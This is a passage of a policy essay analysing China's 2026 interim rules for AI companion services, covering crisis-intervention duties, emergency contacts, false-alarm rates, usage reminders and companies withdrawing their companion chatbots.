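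The rules no longer provide for a human takeover. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), gives the new duty in Article 13. When a user clearly shows an extreme situation that threatens life or health, such as carrying out suicide or self-harm, the operator must intervene with appropriate help and other necessary measures, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The same duty now covers users who are suffering a major financial loss.

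The list of subjects for safety assessments changed to match. The draft required operators to report on human takeovers, while the final version refers to identifying extreme situations, emergency responses and the management of interventions. An operator may still bring in a counsellor, but an automated message and a call to the user's mother could apparently satisfy Article 13.

Lawyers differ slightly on how strict the remaining duty is. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write that operators must contact someone "when necessary". Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the contact as mandatory, and City-Yuwa's translation has no "when necessary" qualification. The stricter reading seems closer to the text of the rules.

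### Why the requirement may have gone

The final measures do not explain the change. Outside observers mostly cite practicality. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* warned that the draft's duties would be extremely hard to turn into working procedures. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* later read the removal as part of a more pragmatic approach. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) lists it among several changes that generally made compliance easier for companies.

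A rough calculation supports this explanation. The measures require a safety assessment once a service has 100,000 monthly users. If all of them used it every week and 0.15 per cent explicitly raised suicide, as in OpenAI's estimate, about 150 people a week would need a human takeover. At 20 minutes each, that is 50 hours of work. But users could need help at any time, and keeping one counsellor available for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees. Together they would handle about 21 conversations a day, and a second user would still have to wait if two crises overlapped.

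A service with 100 million weekly users would use its staff more efficiently but would need at least 1,250 people, not counting the staff needed to handle false alarms. Companion services might need more, since lonely or distressed people may be especially likely to use them.

The revised text also gives more weight to the industry's growth. 董 and 汪 (2026), two intellectual property scholars at Xiamen University, note in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that Article 3 now mentions giving equal weight to development and security. They warn that excessive regulation could raise companies' costs and hold back new products, although they would put safety first if the two goals conflicted. Cost and feasibility are the most likely reasons officials removed the takeover, though none of this proves it.

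Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, called the takeover "striking and logistically complicated" and cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that users who believe a conversation is private may become more distressed if a stranger suddenly appears in it. This is a good reason to ask users before a counsellor joins, or at least to tell them one is joining, but a weaker reason to have no counsellor, since some users would accept the offer.

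Human takeover could conceivably return through a later technical standard. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese regulators often put general duties in a regulation and leave the details to such standards. A standard could define the "necessary measures" in Article 13 more precisely, perhaps by requiring large services to provide a human response.

### When the contact is the wrong person

China's final measures dropped the counsellor but extended the emergency contact requirement to more users. The draft required operators to collect a contact from minors and elderly users when they registered. Article 12 of the final measures applies to users in general, so an adult who wants to talk to an AI companion must name someone the company may call in a crisis.

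Alerting a user's contact is easier to staff than having a person take over the conversation, because the family provides the help. The contact may also live nearby and be able to stay all night. But they might be asleep, untrained or no longer on speaking terms with the user. OpenAI's Trusted Contact has to accept the role in advance, whereas the Chinese measures do not require the contact to agree to the role or even know about it.

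Some users are in danger from the person who would be notified. A teenager might write about suicide because a parent is violent or would throw them out for being gay. Adam's Law lets a California operator withhold a notification that would endanger the child and give the child a direct route to a helpline instead. Article 13 has no similar exception, although it refers generally to protecting the user's privacy. An operator would usually know too little about the family to judge such cases well, which is another reason to ask the user first when there is time.

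False alarms add to the harm. If an operator contacted a relative for every alert from the 99 per cent detector, about seven families would receive a false warning for every one that received a correct warning. Under the threshold rule for risk triggers, contacting relatives would be worthwhile on average only if a correct warning prevented more than about seven times the harm a false one caused. The 99.9 per cent detector would produce about three false warnings for every four correct ones.

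Sending the police to someone's home requires much better evidence. A false alarm could frighten the user, reveal a private conversation to the household and, in some places, lead to an involuntary hospital stay. Users who hear about such visits may also start to hint instead of speaking openly, and detectors are worst at recognising hints. Colorado requires referrals to crisis services rather than law enforcement, which avoids much of this danger but leaves the user to contact the service.

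Dong and Wang, the Xiamen scholars, want to identify vulnerable users before a crisis. They criticise the measures for dividing people only by age and making no special provision for adults with mental illness or intellectual disabilities. They propose assessing a user's risk before the user opens an especially immersive feature and again if the user's behaviour changes, with a human review for anyone who disputes the result. Banks already do something similar when they check whether an investment suits a customer.

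Such an assessment could help an operator decide which alerts to answer first. But it would collect sensitive health information from everyone to find a minority, and people who wanted the feature could lie. Dong and Wang would forbid companies to use the results for pricing or profiling, and would not normally let them exclude anyone from the service. These limits are sensible, but enforcing them would require additional inspection.

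### Two hours, and who falls outside the rules

The Chinese measures also include a modest time-based rule. The draft required that, after two hours of continuous use, a pop-up remind users to pause. Article 18 now requires a message every two hours that only reminds them to watch how long they have been using the service. In City-Yuwa's translation, this reminder applies to every user and a separate duty covers those who seem dependent, although Latham & Watkins present the reminder as a response to signs of dependence.

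The reminder needs no detector or counsellor, so it will work at any hour. A company can build it in an afternoon, whereas emergency responses have to be paid for every night. But the reminder does nothing about a crisis in the first two hours, and a user can ignore it.

Penalties may not change that calculation much. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Staffing one counsellor's post day and night for a year would probably cost more. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, which is a greater threat than the fine.

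The measures apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services that do not. This boundary is awkward because many people begin with everyday tasks and confide in a chatbot only after they come to trust it, as Min and colleagues point out. A study assistant might fall outside the rules in September and become a student's main confidant by December. Hong Yanqing, a scholar who helps to draft Chinese technical standards, has proposed judging the interaction instead of the product. Under this proposal, the rules would apply if the system did at least two of three things: recognise the user's emotions, change its replies in response, and show a structured form of empathy.

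Some companies avoided the problem by removing their companion chatbots. Maynard (2026), in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, reports that Tencent's Yuanbao removed its companions on 30 June, and that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen scheduled their removals for 15 July, the day the measures took effect. The crisis duty may have been only a small part of the reason, because the measures also ban virtual partners for minors and require safety assessments. But users who had been confiding in these companions lost them whether or not anyone else was available to listen.
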